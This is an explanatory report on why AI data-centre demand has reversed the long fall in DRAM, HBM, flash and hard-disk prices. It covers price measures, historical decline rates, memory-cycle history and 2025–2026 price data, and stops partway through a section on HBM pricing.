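# AI demand, the reversal of falling memory and storage prices, and what it means for compute forecasts

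## What are the four kinds of memory and storage, and how are their prices measured?

Computer memory holds the data a computer is working on, and storage keeps data for later. For decades a gigabyte of either cost less than it had a few years earlier, but since 2025 demand from AI data centres has reversed that. In the third quarter of 2026, global revenue from DRAM, the fast working memory in nearly every computer, was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments had grown by only about 4%. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports these figures from the research firm Counterpoint. The average bit of DRAM therefore sold for about four and a half times as much as a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04).

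Many forecasts of AI progress assume that computing hardware keeps getting cheaper, and AI hardware contains a lot of memory. How the price rise affects those forecasts depends on which kind of memory became more expensive and whose price is used. In September 2026, for example, one published quote for a common memory chip was 74% higher than another for the same chip.

### What each product does in an AI server

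An AI server combines several AI chips, or accelerators, with one or two ordinary processors. DRAM holds the data a processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. Servers and PCs mostly use a standard type, DDR5, while phones and some AI servers use LPDDR5X, which draws less power.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but the manufacturer stacks the dies on top of one another and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the stack sits in the same package as the logic die, right next to it. The logic die is the part of the accelerator that does the arithmetic. The short distance and a very wide connection let the accelerator read HBM far faster than DDR5, but nobody can add more HBM later, whereas a server's owner can plug in extra DDR5 modules.

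NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives (SSDs), keeps its data without power but takes much longer to read. Nearline hard disks, the high-capacity drives that data centres use for bulk storage, keep data on spinning magnetic platters. They are slower than flash but cheaper per gigabyte.

When a user asks a chatbot about a long manual uploaded months ago, the file is probably on a hard disk, since nobody has opened it for a while. The data centre copies it to an SSD and then into the server's DRAM. An ordinary processor splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the server sends them to the accelerator's HBM. The HBM already holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, which the server loaded from an SSD when it started.

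*Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026), by the research firm TrendForce, describes the two stages of the accelerator's work. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once and keeps the intermediate results, known as the KV cache. In decode, it writes the answer token by token and reads the weights and the cache again for each one. Decode is therefore usually limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second.

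Speeds differ by a factor of thousands. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation, delivers about 2 terabytes per second, according to TrendForce, so it would take a tenth of a second to read 200 gigabytes. A fast server SSD reading 10 gigabytes per second needs 20 seconds for the same data, and a hard disk reading a quarter of a gigabyte per second needs over 13 minutes. Hard disks are therefore too slow to run a large model from directly, while archiving old manuals doesn't require HBM's speed.

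An AI server needs more ordinary memory than a non-AI server does, in addition to its HBM. Yole Group's *Why DRAM prices keep rising in the age of AI* estimates that a server with eight accelerators holds around 1.6 terabytes of HBM and another 3 terabytes of DDR5. A typical non-AI server built in 2025 has less than 1 terabyte of DRAM altogether.

Inference is the running of a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Training is the earlier process that sets the model's weights by passing huge amounts of data through it. The computation in both is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Price-performance is the amount of computing that a dollar of hardware delivers, usually measured in operations per second per dollar. An accelerator that costs $40,000 and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second has a price-performance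 of 5 × 10¹⁰. If more expensive memory adds $10,000 to the price, price-performance falls by a fifth, to 4 × 10¹⁰, even though the chip is just as fast.

### From wafers to gigabytes

A memory factory, or fab, builds hundreds of identical circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, then cuts the wafer into bare chips called dies. The main commercial measure is the number of working bits per wafer. For example, a wafer that yields 900 working dies of 16 gigabits each produces 14,400 gigabits, or 1,800 gigabytes. Engineers raise that output by shrinking the memory cells and reducing the number of defective dies. Making HBM lowers it, because a gigabyte of HBM can take up to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DDR5, according to Yole Group's estimate.

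Three firms make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 37.8% of revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, or 87% in total, according to TrendForce data in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The economics of fabs explain much of this concentration. A new fab costs billions of dollars, takes two to three years to reach volume production, and makes a standard product that buyers can get from a rival. When prices collapse, the makers with the fewest bits per wafer lose the most money. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, and Japan's Elpida filed for bankruptcy in 2012, after which Micron bought it. China's CXMT is expanding, but Yole Group notes that it sells mainly to domestic customers.

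NAND supply is somewhat less concentrated. The three largest suppliers, Samsung, SK hynix and China's YMTC, shipped 61% of NAND in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026).

The industry measures the capacity of chips in gigabits (Gb) but labels modules and drives in gigabytes (GB). One gigabyte is eight gigabits, so a price of $1.90 per gigabit equals $15.20 per gigabyte. People often confuse the two units, and reading a per-gigabit price as a per-gigabyte price makes memory seem eight times cheaper than it is.

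### Contract, spot, retail and average prices

Most memory is sold at contract prices, which a memory maker and a large buyer agree on, usually for a quarter or a year. Some buyers also sign long-term agreements, which fix volumes for several years and often limit the price. The terms are confidential. According to its *Price Information Center*, DRAMeXchange, a division of TrendForce, asks PC makers what they paid for DRAM and memory makers what they charged, then publishes only a high, a low and an average. It surveys server modules and data-centre SSDs separately, so a headline "DRAM contract price" may be a price for PC makers and a poor guide to what a cloud company pays.

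The spot price is what brokers, distributors and module makers pay one another for chips for immediate delivery. DRAMeXchange updates it three times a day, mainly from actual transactions. The market is small and quotes vary widely. On 11 March 2026, the spot price of one type of 16Gb DDR5 chip ranged from $26 to $52, according to DRAMeXchange (2026).

Spot and contract prices can differ widely. An 8Gb chip of DDR4, the standard before DDR5, holds one gigabyte, so its price is also the price per gigabyte. Its average spot price was $45.36 on 8 September 2026, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026), while its average contract price at the end of that month was $26.00, according to TrendForce (2026). By 27 November the spot price had fallen to $42.71, although TrendForce expected contract prices of conventional DRAM to rise by 10–15% that quarter.

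Spot and contract prices have split like this before. In July 2019 spot prices rose by 24% while the contract price of mainstream 8GB DDR4 products fell by 10.5%. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) attributed the split partly to a spot market too small to reduce the makers' unsold stock by much. At other times spot prices do give early warning. NAND spot prices had dropped by about 20% before the contract price fell 8% in November 2026, its first decline in 23 months, according to 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2025) advises watching contract prices, which seems right for the cost of AI computing because the big cloud companies buy mostly under contract.

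HBM has no public spot market. Accelerator makers buy it on confidential contracts, so the published prices are analysts' rough estimates. For example, TrendForce gave a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

Converting these quotes to dollars per gigabyte puts them side by side:

| Product | Measure | Date | Dollars per gigabyte | Source |
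|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 laptop module, 8GB | Contract | 30 September 2026 | 16.63 | TrendForce |
| DDR4 laptop module, 8GB | Contract | 30 September 2026 | 18.50 | TrendForce |
| DDR4 chip, 8Gb | Contract | 30 September 2026 | 26.00 | TrendForce |
| DDR3 chip, 4Gb | Contract | 30 September 2026 | 30.40 | TrendForce |
| DDR5 chip, 16Gb | Spot | 27 November 2026 | 30.17 | 권 |
| DDR4 chip, 8Gb | Spot | 27 November 2026 | 42.71 | 권 |
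| HBM4 | Analysts' range | 2027 | 24–44 | EconoTimes |

A gigabyte of DDR4 costs less on a finished module than as a loose chip, probably because the buyers of laptop modules are large PC makers with more bargaining power. Older standards also cost more than newer ones. In the contract quotes, DDR3, which dates from 2007, is priced above DDR4. This happens to parts near the end of their life. The three big makers are moving to newer production processes, smaller firms such as Nanya and Winbond are filling the gap, and a customer whose product needs DDR3 can't use DDR5 instead. A chart of DDR4 prices in 2026 therefore reflects both the general shortage and the retirement of DDR4.

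Retail prices are what shops and websites charge the public, and the price per gigabyte can differ between kits of different sizes. In *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少*, 佐藤 (2026) found a pair of 64GB DDR5 modules at ¥550,000, or about ¥4,300 per gigabyte, in Tokyo's Akihabara district in early November 2026. The cheapest pair of 16GB modules there cost just under ¥60,000, or less than ¥1,900 per gigabyte, so the larger kit cost more than twice as much per gigabyte.

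The average selling price is a maker's revenue divided by the bits it shipped. It covers every sale, including confidential ones, but it changes with the mix of products as well as with prices. A maker that shifts its output from cheap phone memory to expensive HBM will report a higher average even if no customer pays more. The mix can also limit a rise in the average. SK hynix had the largest proportion of HBM among the big three in the second quarter of 2026, and this limited the rise in its average price while ordinary DRAM prices were soaring, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The "four and a half times" at the start of this section is based on average selling prices.

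Any of these prices can be nominal, meaning in the dollars of the day, or adjusted for inflation. If consumer prices rise by 20% while memory stays at $4 per gigabyte, memory has become a sixth cheaper after adjusting for inflation. The adjustment matters a lot over half a century but hardly at all over one year of the current shortage.

### The Stanford dataset and its limits

Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which David Shim maintains, is the most convenient public source for long comparisons. It continues John C. McCallum's list, with DRAM prices back to 1957 and hard disk prices back to 1956. Since mid-2024, Shim has recorded the price of the cheapest new consumer product on Amazon each month. NAND prices come from Amazon as far back as 2016, with four approximate points for earlier years. The main series is in nominal dollars, and the chart can switch to constant 2024 dollars.

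The dataset records the cheapest listed retail price, not an average or a confirmed sale price. The product with the lowest price per gigabyte may be a small module one month and a large one the next, or it may change from a current standard to an old one that a seller is clearing out. If a shop discounts its last DDR3 modules, the overall DRAM price can fall even if DDR5 prices haven't changed. The dataset lists each item's generation, so users can check for this.

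For questions about AI, the more serious limit is that the hard disk and SSD series leave out data-centre drives in the years that rely on Amazon data, and the recent DRAM series covers only consumer modules. The HBM figures are sparse estimates from TrendForce and the research firm SemiAnalysis. These limits have little effect on the long-term trend, because an error of a factor of two is small compared with a fall of many orders of magnitude, but an error of that size would badly distort an estimate of what a cloud company paid for memory in 2026.

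### Price and production cost

All these measures are prices, which can change a lot while the cost of production stays the same. If the fab spends $3,600 to make the 1,800-gigabyte wafer described earlier, production costs $2 per gigabyte. In a glut, the maker may have to sell at $2 or even less, since most of the money went into the building and machines and can't be recovered by holding back sales. In a shortage, buyers outbid each other and the same gigabyte sells for $15. It still costs $2 to make, so the other $13 is profit.

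The makers don't publish their cost per bit, but the evidence points strongly to a rise of this kind. Revenue more than quadrupled in a year while shipments grew 4%, and probably no cost in a fab could have grown that fast. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) lists record profitability among the changes in the DRAM market.

Forecasters need this distinction to judge how long memory will stay expensive. A company building a data centre in 2026 has to pay the market price, so its budget buys fewer accelerators whatever the reason for the high price. But the long decline in memory prices came from getting more bits out of each wafer. If bits per wafer are still rising during the shortage, prices could fall a long way once supply catches up. If that growth has slowed, prices will stay above the old trend even after the shortage ends.

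## How steadily did memory and storage get cheaper before the AI boom?

The price of a gigabyte of DRAM fell roughly a trillion-fold between 1957 and 2018, but the decline slowed sharply after 2010. Bergal (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, estimated the rates of decline from McCallum's price list, which Stanford's dataset continues, and from a graph by the semiconductor market research firm Objective Analysis.

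| Dataset | Annual fall, whole period | Time to fall tenfold | Annual fall after 2010 | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum, 1957–2018 | 36% | 5.1 years | 15% | 14 years |
| Objective Analysis, 1991–2019 | 33% | 5.8 years | 12% | 18.5 years |

If DRAM prices fall 36% a year, $100 worth of DRAM costs about $11 five years later. At 15% a year it costs $44, and at 12% it costs $53.

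Bergal didn't know where Objective Analysis got its data and warned that it might have come from McCallum's list, so the agreement between the two may do little to confirm either. The whole-period rates include the slow years after 2010, so prices fell faster than 36% a year before then.

### Did AI reverse a 63-year trend?

In a popular account, AI reversed a 63-year trend of falling prices, counting from 1957 to 2020, when Bergal's article was published. In August 2026 TechSpot reported on charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire in which memory prices had climbed back to their 2007 level. TechSpot described this as erasing "decades of steady, exponential cost reductions" and cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that prices were more than five times their level at the start of 2024.

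Memory and storage prices did change direction, but they had not been falling steadily before that. If DRAM prices had kept falling after 2010 at their average rate for the whole period, a gigabyte in 2019 would have cost about a twelfth of what it did. The nine-year slowdown therefore moved prices further from the old trend than a fivefold rise would have.

The slowdown in price declines also makes the surge look more dramatic, and it partly explains why AI demand could undo so many years of progress. A fivefold price rise reverses less than four years of declines at 36% a year, but ten to thirteen years of declines at 12–15% a year.

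### Why DRAM slowed down

Memory gets cheaper mainly when makers fit more bits onto the same area of silicon. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, give a simple formula for the effect. If a square centimetre always costs the same to make, and the number of bits on it grows by a fraction α each year, the cost per bit falls each year by

β = α / (1 + α)

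For example, if density doubles every two years, α is 41% and the cost per bit falls by 29% a year.

The formula fits DRAM's best years well. In *Memory Mania*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) say that density doubled every 18 months for much of the industry's history. At that rate, density grows 59% a year and the formula gives a 37% annual fall in cost, almost exactly what Bergal measured. Over the past decade, though, density only doubled, which is growth of 7% a year and gives an annual fall in cost of just under 7%. Prices fell faster than this in the 2010s, so part of the decline probably came from other savings or from thinner profits.

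Growth in the capacity of a single memory die has slowed too. Capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8Gb dies of 2014 will take more than ten years, according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

The reason is the design of the memory cell, which has barely changed since the late 1970s. As *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) explains, each cell has one capacitor, which stores a bit as a small electric charge, and one transistor. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and a wire called the bitline, which many cells share. To read the bit, the chip turns on the transistor and lets the charge flow onto the bitline. A sense amplifier at the end of the bitline compares its voltage with that of an idle neighbour to determine whether the bit was a 1 or a 0. Reading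 drains the capacitor, so the sense amplifier then writes the full charge back. Capacitors also leak, so the chip has to refresh every cell as often as every 32 milliseconds.

The signal is very weak. A freshly written capacitor holds about 40,000 electrons, which produce roughly one volt at its capacitance of 6–7 femtofarads. The bitline has a capacitance of more than 30 femtofarads, so when the charge spreads over both, the voltage drops to less than a fifth of a volt, even before any leakage. Halving the capacitor's capacitance would leave only about a tenth of a volt, and the sense amplifiers are also shrinking and getting less sensitive.

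Makers therefore have to build capacitors taller to keep the capacitance up as each one gets less chip area. The capacitor is roughly a cylinder that stores its charge along the wall. If its diameter halves, it needs twice the height to keep the same wall area, and its ratio of height to width quadruples. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Is DRAM's Future?* illustrates the shape with a picture of the Burj Khalifa, but the capacitor is far thinner for its height. It is about 1,000 nanometres tall and a few tens of nanometres wide, and the ratio is approaching 100 to 1.

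To make one, a fab has to etch a deep, perfectly straight hole and then coat its walls with several flawless layers, each a few nanometres thick. This often goes wrong. The dissertation *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) warned of error rates as high as one bit in 10,000 as cells shrank below 20 nanometres, which would mean about 1.7 million bad bits on a 16Gb die.

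Engineers can still make memory cells smaller. Samsung's 1c process gets about 70% more bits from a wafer than its older 1a process at the same yield, according to Patel and colleagues. But Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Future of Memory* that newer processes shrink the cell without making it cheaper, because the capacitors are expensive to etch. Counting bits per wafer can therefore overstate progress, since the cost per bit doesn't change if a wafer holds 70% more bits but costs 70% more to process.

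There are still ways to make DRAM denser, but none would clearly restore the old pace. The present cell layout may not last beyond a 10-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond*. Standing the transistor upright would shrink a cell to two-thirds of its current area, a one-off density gain of at most 50%. Stacking cells in three dimensions could increase density much more, but Dayo and colleagues point out that nobody knows what it would cost.

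### Flash kept improving, hard disks slowed

Flash makers already stack memory cells in three dimensions. A flash cell traps its charge in a thin film and doesn't need a tall capacitor, so makers can stack many layers of cells and etch holes through many of them at once. Each added layer provides more bits without requiring smaller cells.

Fontana and colleagues found that NAND density was growing by 33% a year with no sign of slowing, which their formula converts into a 25% annual fall in cost per bit. When Ma and Patterson wrote in 2026, flash capacity was still doubling every three years, which is growth of 26% a year and, by the same formula, a 21% annual fall in cost. Both figures probably overstate the fall, because the formula assumes that a square centimetre of NAND costs the same every year, but each extra layer needs extra processing.

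Stanford found no long-run price list for flash comparable to McCallum's, so density is a better guide than price for the years before 2016.

Hard disks have a much longer record. According to The Register (2014), a square inch of disk held 2,000 bits in 1956 and 100 billion by 2005. That is an increase of about 44% a year, in line with Kryder's law, the observation that disk density more than doubles every two years. The pace dropped around 2007 or 2008, according to StorageNewsletter's *Moore's Law Turns 50*. David Rosenthal wrote on the storage blog dshr (2020) that disk makers had gone about four years without cutting costs through smaller bits and had needed other methods, such as fitting more platters into each drive.

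The fall in prices slowed as well. *HDD Cost/GB Calculated on 75,000 Drives* (Klein, 2017) put the price of a gigabyte of hard drive storage at around $500,000 in 1981 and less than $0.03 in 2017, a fall of about 37% a year. An earlier article from Backblaze, the storage company Klein wrote for, gave the 1981 price as over $1 million, but this changes the annual rate by only about one percentage point because the period is so long.

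Backblaze's own purchases are a better guide to recent decades, because it buys thousands of drives at a time on contract, as a data centre does. Its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* reports that it paid 11.4 cents per gigabyte in 2009, 3.3 cents in 2017 and 1.44 cents in November 2022, a fall of about 14% a year. The article's figure of "over 9% per year" since 2017 divides the total percentage fall evenly across the years. The compound rate for that period is about 15%.

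Disk prices more than halved in the five years after 2017, when Klein declared their "race to zero" over. Even a slower decline can therefore produce a large drop over several years.

The decline was also uneven. Floods in Thailand in the second half of 2011 caused a worldwide shortage of hard disks, and prices took about two years to return to their earlier level.

### How memory booms turn into busts

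DRAM prices swing even without a flood. Patel and colleagues describe a cycle that starts when a new use for memory raises demand faster than makers can respond. In the early 1990s the new use was Windows. PCs with text screens had run on 1–2 megabytes of DRAM, but Windows PCs came with 4–8 megabytes, and PC sales were growing quickly. The makers had just come through a long slump and built little new capacity. In 1993 and 1994 most of their fabs ran at full capacity and still couldn't meet demand. Prices rose sharply, and the leading makers' gross margins went well above 50%.

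High prices encourage every maker to build at the same time. A new fab takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*, so a maker has to commit the money long before it knows what the price will be or how much capacity its rivals will add.

Suppose buyers want 120 units of memory and the industry can make 100. Three makers see the high price, and each builds enough capacity for another 15 units. A few years later, the industry can make 145. Each maker's decision was reasonable on its own, but together they create a glut unless demand has grown by 25 units.

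Something like this happened in the 1990s. Chip makers announced about 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996, while better yields got more bits out of each wafer. DRAM prices fell by more than 60%.

Makers are slow to cut production when prices fall. In the earlier example, a gigabyte cost $2 to make. Suppose $0.80 of that pays for materials, power and wages. A maker that sells the gigabyte for $1.30 loses $0.70 on paper, but because the fab is already paid for, it is still $0.50 better off than if it shut down. It therefore keeps the fab running and continues moving to newer processes, which adds more bits to a market that already has too many.

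Eventually the makers cut investment and the weakest go bankrupt, as Qimonda and Elpida did. (In the mid-1990s there were still about 20 significant DRAM makers.) When demand next jumps, there are too few fabs to meet it, and prices rise again.

The boom of 2009 and 2010 followed this pattern. Smartphones and the first big cloud data centres arrived just after makers had slashed investment in the financial crisis. The boom was short, and the contract price of a common DDR3 product fell by 46%, from about $46.50 in the first half of 2010 to $25 in November. Patel and colleagues give the product's capacity as 2 gigabits, but at that price it was almost certainly a 2-gigabyte module, which would put the peak price at about $23 per gigabyte.

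In 2017 and 2018 the demand came from servers, and makers again responded with new capacity. Then the big cloud companies slowed their purchases and prices fell, though the size of the fall is less certain. The price of DRAM in 16Gb chips had peaked at nearly $5 per gigabyte, presumably in this boom, according to a 2024 article by Patel and colleagues. By November 2019 generic DRAM was down to $2.60, according to *DRAM prices hit historic low*, a post on ksec's personal blog. If the two series are comparable, the price fell by a little under half.

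The pandemic added panic buying. People working and studying at home needed PCs and cloud services, while labour shortages and late equipment deliveries limited production at the fabs. Buyers placed two or three orders for the same memory, hoping one would arrive, so makers couldn't tell how much of the demand was real. Prices peaked in 2021. Hutcheson (2025) reports in *DRAM Super-Cycle?* that by the first quarter of 2023 there was enough unsold memory to last 31 weeks. Generic DRAM had dropped from above $3 per gigabyte to about $1.30, which ksec noted was often below the cost of making it.

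Busts of similar size matter more now than they did in the 1990s because prices' underlying decline is slower. The last column below shows how many years the trend would have taken to produce each fall, using a decline of 36% a year for the 1990s and 15% a year since 2010.

| Bust | Boom before it | Fall in price | Equivalent years of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Windows PCs | More than 60% | At least 2 |
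| 2010 | Smartphones and cloud | 46% | About 4 |
| 2018–19 | Servers | Roughly 48% | About 4 |
| 2022–23 | Pandemic | Roughly 57% | About 5 |

Rising density also used to soften booms. When it grew by 59% a year, makers could ship far more bits without building new fabs. Density now grows by only 7% a year, so makers depend much more on new fabs, which open years after demand rises.

Hutcheson regards the 2025 shortage as partly a classic reversal after the 2023 glut. That seems right about how the surge began, however it ends, because makers had just been through a bust and were wary of building when a new use for memory came along. The market's history of such reversals therefore also bears on the claim, in The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market*, that AI has broken the market's "oldest rule" by raising prices when they should have been falling.

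### Was DRAM still getting cheaper at all?

Some researchers think the slowdown went further than Bergal's figures suggest. Dayo and colleagues describe DRAM's cost per byte as flat for over a decade, and *Towards Memory Specialization* (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025) describes 15 years of stagnation. But Ma and Patterson found that the cost of a gigabyte of DDR4 fell by 46% between 2022 and 2025.

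Much of this disagreement comes from where in the price cycle the measurement starts and stops. Notebookcheck reported that the contract price of an 8Gb DDR4 chip, which holds one gigabyte, was $25 in August 2026, 8.6 times its price in June 2016. That puts the 2016 price at about $2.90 per gigabyte. In 2024, DRAM in 16Gb chips cost around $3 per gigabyte, about the same as eight years earlier. But from 2016 to early 2023, when DRAM cost $1.30 per gigabyte, the price fell by about 11% a year. From the 2010 peak of $23 to 2024, it fell by about 14% a year, close to Bergal's estimate.

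Most of that nearly eightfold fall came between 2010 and 2016, so describing the full fifteen years as stagnation seems too strong. The case for a plateau after 2016 is better, but prices were probably low that year, just before a boom, and starting from a low price makes later declines look smaller.

In *The Kernel's Write*, Shim, Mohr and Levis (2026) distinguish the plateau in cost per bit from the AI surge. They expect that new capacity may end the surge but won't make cost per bit fall again, because DRAM capacitors will be just as hard to make. On the evidence available in 2024, it was reasonable to forecast that DRAM would get 0% to 15% cheaper a year on average, with booms and with busts that could halve the price within a year or two.

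## What has happened to DRAM and HBM prices since 2020?

A gigabyte of ordinary DRAM cost about $3 in 2024 and $24 in September 2026. Almost all of the increase came after October 2025. A forecast that DRAM would get 0–15% cheaper each year would have put the 2026 price at $2.20 to $3, between an eleventh and an eighth of the actual price. HBM prices have moved differently because makers fix them for a year at a time, and analysts expect them to rise further in 2027.

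### From the 2021 peak to the surge

| Date | Dollars per gigabyte | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 2.60 | Generic DRAM |
| 2021 peak | Just over 3 | Generic DRAM |
| Early 2023 | 1.30 | Generic DRAM |
| 2024 | About 3 | DRAM in 16Gb chips |
| October 2025 | 4.35 | 16Gb DDR5 chip, contract |
| September 2026 | 24.00 | 16Gb DDR5 chip, contract |

The generic DRAM prices come from ksec's blog, except the 2024 price, which comes from Patel and colleagues' 2024 article. The DDR5 prices come from TechRadar, which reports that a 16Gb chip rose from $8.70 to $48. The chip holds two gigabytes, so the table halves its price to get the price per gigabyte. Small differences between rows from different sources mean little, so the table doesn't show whether DRAM cost more in 2021 or in 2024. But the eighteenfold rise since early 2023 is far too large to be caused by switching sources.

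DRAM prices rose only mildly in the pandemic boom, peaking in 2021 not far above their November 2019 low. The bust that followed was much more severe, and the recovery only brought prices back to roughly their 2021 level.

The size of the surge therefore depends heavily on the starting point. By September 2026 the price was 18 times its early 2023 level, 8 times its 2021 peak and 5.5 times its October 2025 level. J.P. Morgan's estimate of a more than fivefold rise since the start of 2024 includes part of the recovery from the bust, some of which would probably have happened without AI. The rise since October 2025 is a better measure of the effect of AI demand, although AI servers probably contributed to the 2024 recovery too.

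The $24 price is also higher than most buyers paid. Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM sold in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte. That average covers the whole quarter and includes buyers whose long-term agreements limit the price. It is close to the $16.63 per gigabyte that PC makers were paying for DDR5 laptop modules at the end of September. A large buyer probably paid closer to $15 than $24, although server modules can cost more than laptop modules.

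Even the average 2026 price of $15.20 per gigabyte was nearly double the peak of the 2018 boom. According to TechRadar, Counterpoint put that peak at about $1 per gigabit, or $8 per gigabyte, for server modules.

Revenue rose 369%, to nearly $200 billion, with 4% more bits shipped, which implies that the average price rose about 4.5-fold, from $3.40 to $15.20 per gigabyte. The 4% is uncertain because TechRadar describes it as growth over the year in one place and growth "in the quarter" in another. If shipments instead grew 20% over the year, the average price rose 3.9-fold, and higher prices still account for most of the extra revenue.

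### The surge quarter by quarter

TrendForce regularly forecasts the quarterly change in the contract price of conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM). Linking these forecasts gives a price series that uses the same measure throughout. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) gives the forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) gives the one for the third quarter of 2026.

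*Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the forecast for the second quarter of 2026. For the first quarter, the table uses Samsung's statement, reported in the same article, that its own prices rose 90%. The last column shows the changes multiplied together, using the midpoint of each range.

| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Price relative to 3Q25 | Source |
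|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q25 | 45–50% | 1.5 | SemiMedia |
| 1Q26 | 90% (Samsung only) | 2.8 | Roytburg |
| 2Q26 | 58–63% | 4.5 | Roytburg |
| 3Q26 | 13–18% | 5.2 | TrendForce |
| 4Q26 | 10–15% | 5.8 | EconoTimes |
| 1Q27 | 5–10% | 6.3 | EconoTimes |
| 2Q27 | 3–8% | 6.6 | EconoTimes |
| 3Q27 | 0–5% | 6.8 | EconoTimes |
| 4Q27 | 0–5% | 7.0 | EconoTimes |

By this method, contract prices rose 5.2-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 4.5-fold for the average selling price and 5.5-fold for a DDR5 chip. The agreement is reassuring because most of the table consists of forecasts and one row comes from a single company. The average selling price should show the smallest rise because it includes HBM sold at prices set annually.

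Most of the increase came in the three quarters between the summer of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when prices more than quadrupled. Price growth then slowed sharply. TrendForce attributed the slowdown to PC and smartphone makers reaching the limit of what they could afford, and to the long-term agreements that cover part of the server market. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망* (심, 2026) gives much the same reasons for the fourth quarter, when price caps in those agreements took effect.

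Some of the slowdown also arises because the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage of a higher price. A rise of 10–15% on a $48 chip is $4.80 to $7.20, which is more than half of what the entire chip cost in October 2025. Even at this slower rate, buyers may still face a larger dollar increase than in a typical year before the surge.

In early December 2026, prices were still setting records, but buyers were resisting. The contract price of an 8Gb DDR4 chip rose from $26.00 in September to $27.50 in October. In November, the price of ordinary PC DRAM rose for the eighth month in a row, though more slowly because PC demand was weak, according to Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026).

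A day later, Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) cited a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that DRAM prices had set a record for the tenth month in a row and were more than double their level at the end of 2025. The table implies a rise closer to fourfold since the fourth quarter of 2025, so Nikkei may follow a product whose price rose less. Some buyers, including Chinese companies, had started to postpone purchases because of the price.

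Spot prices were already slipping, with a 16Gb DDR5 chip averaging $60.33 on 27 November, down 0.7% from the previous quote, according to 권. That was still 26% above the September contract price, so contract prices could keep rising for a while even as spot prices fell. Shops were raising prices too. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) put the average US price of a 32GB DDR5 kit at about $675 in late November, or $21 per gigabyte.

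### Is memory as expensive as it was in 2007?

In August 2026, Daniel Lemire wrote on X that memory cost about as much per unit as in 2007, and that the price surge had undone about 20 years of progress. Tom's Hardware's *Scientist says RAM pricing has reverted to normalized 2007 levels* checked this against Stanford's retail dataset. DDR5 then cost $11.41 to $13.28 per gigabyte. DDR2 had last cost that much in 2008, when it ranged from about $11 to $15, so Lemire's comparison was right to within a year or so in nominal dollars.

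Tom's Hardware found that, after adjusting for inflation, memory prices in August 2026 were the highest since 2011. In 2024 dollars, DDR5 cost $10.94 to $12.74 per gigabyte in August 2026, compared with $11.85 for DDR3 in 2011. The adjustment barely changes the DDR5 price because it removes only two years of inflation, but it raises older prices much more. US consumer prices rose by about 46% between 2008 and 2024, so a gigabyte that sold for $12 in 2008 cost about $17.50 in 2024 dollars.

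The surge therefore undid about 15 years of progress, not 20. For judging how affordable memory is, the adjusted comparison is the better one.

Contract prices point to a similar date. The DDR3 contract price that Patel and colleagues describe fell from about $23 per gigabyte in the first half of 2010 to about $12.50 in November. In September 2026, PC makers paid $16.63 per gigabyte for DDR5 laptop modules, which in nominal dollars is less than the DDR3 price in the first half of 2010 but more than the price that November. The "record" prices in news reports are usually records for one product, such as an 8Gb DDR4 chip, whose price history can't go back further than DDR4 itself.

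Retail prices may also not yet have reflected the full surge. Stanford's cheapest DDR5 listings in August were well below the September contract price for laptop modules, probably because shops were still selling stock they had bought earlier. A comparison using contract prices would have made memory look even more expensive.

### How HBM prices diverged from ordinary DRAM

Before the surge, HBM was rising in price while ordinary DRAM was getting cheaper. Ma and Patterson found that a gigabyte of HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, a rise of 16% a year. They also found that the price of DDR4 fell 46% between 2022 and 2025, which works out at 19% a year. If DDR4 fell at a steady rate, HBM's price relative to DDR4 doubled between 2023 and 2025.

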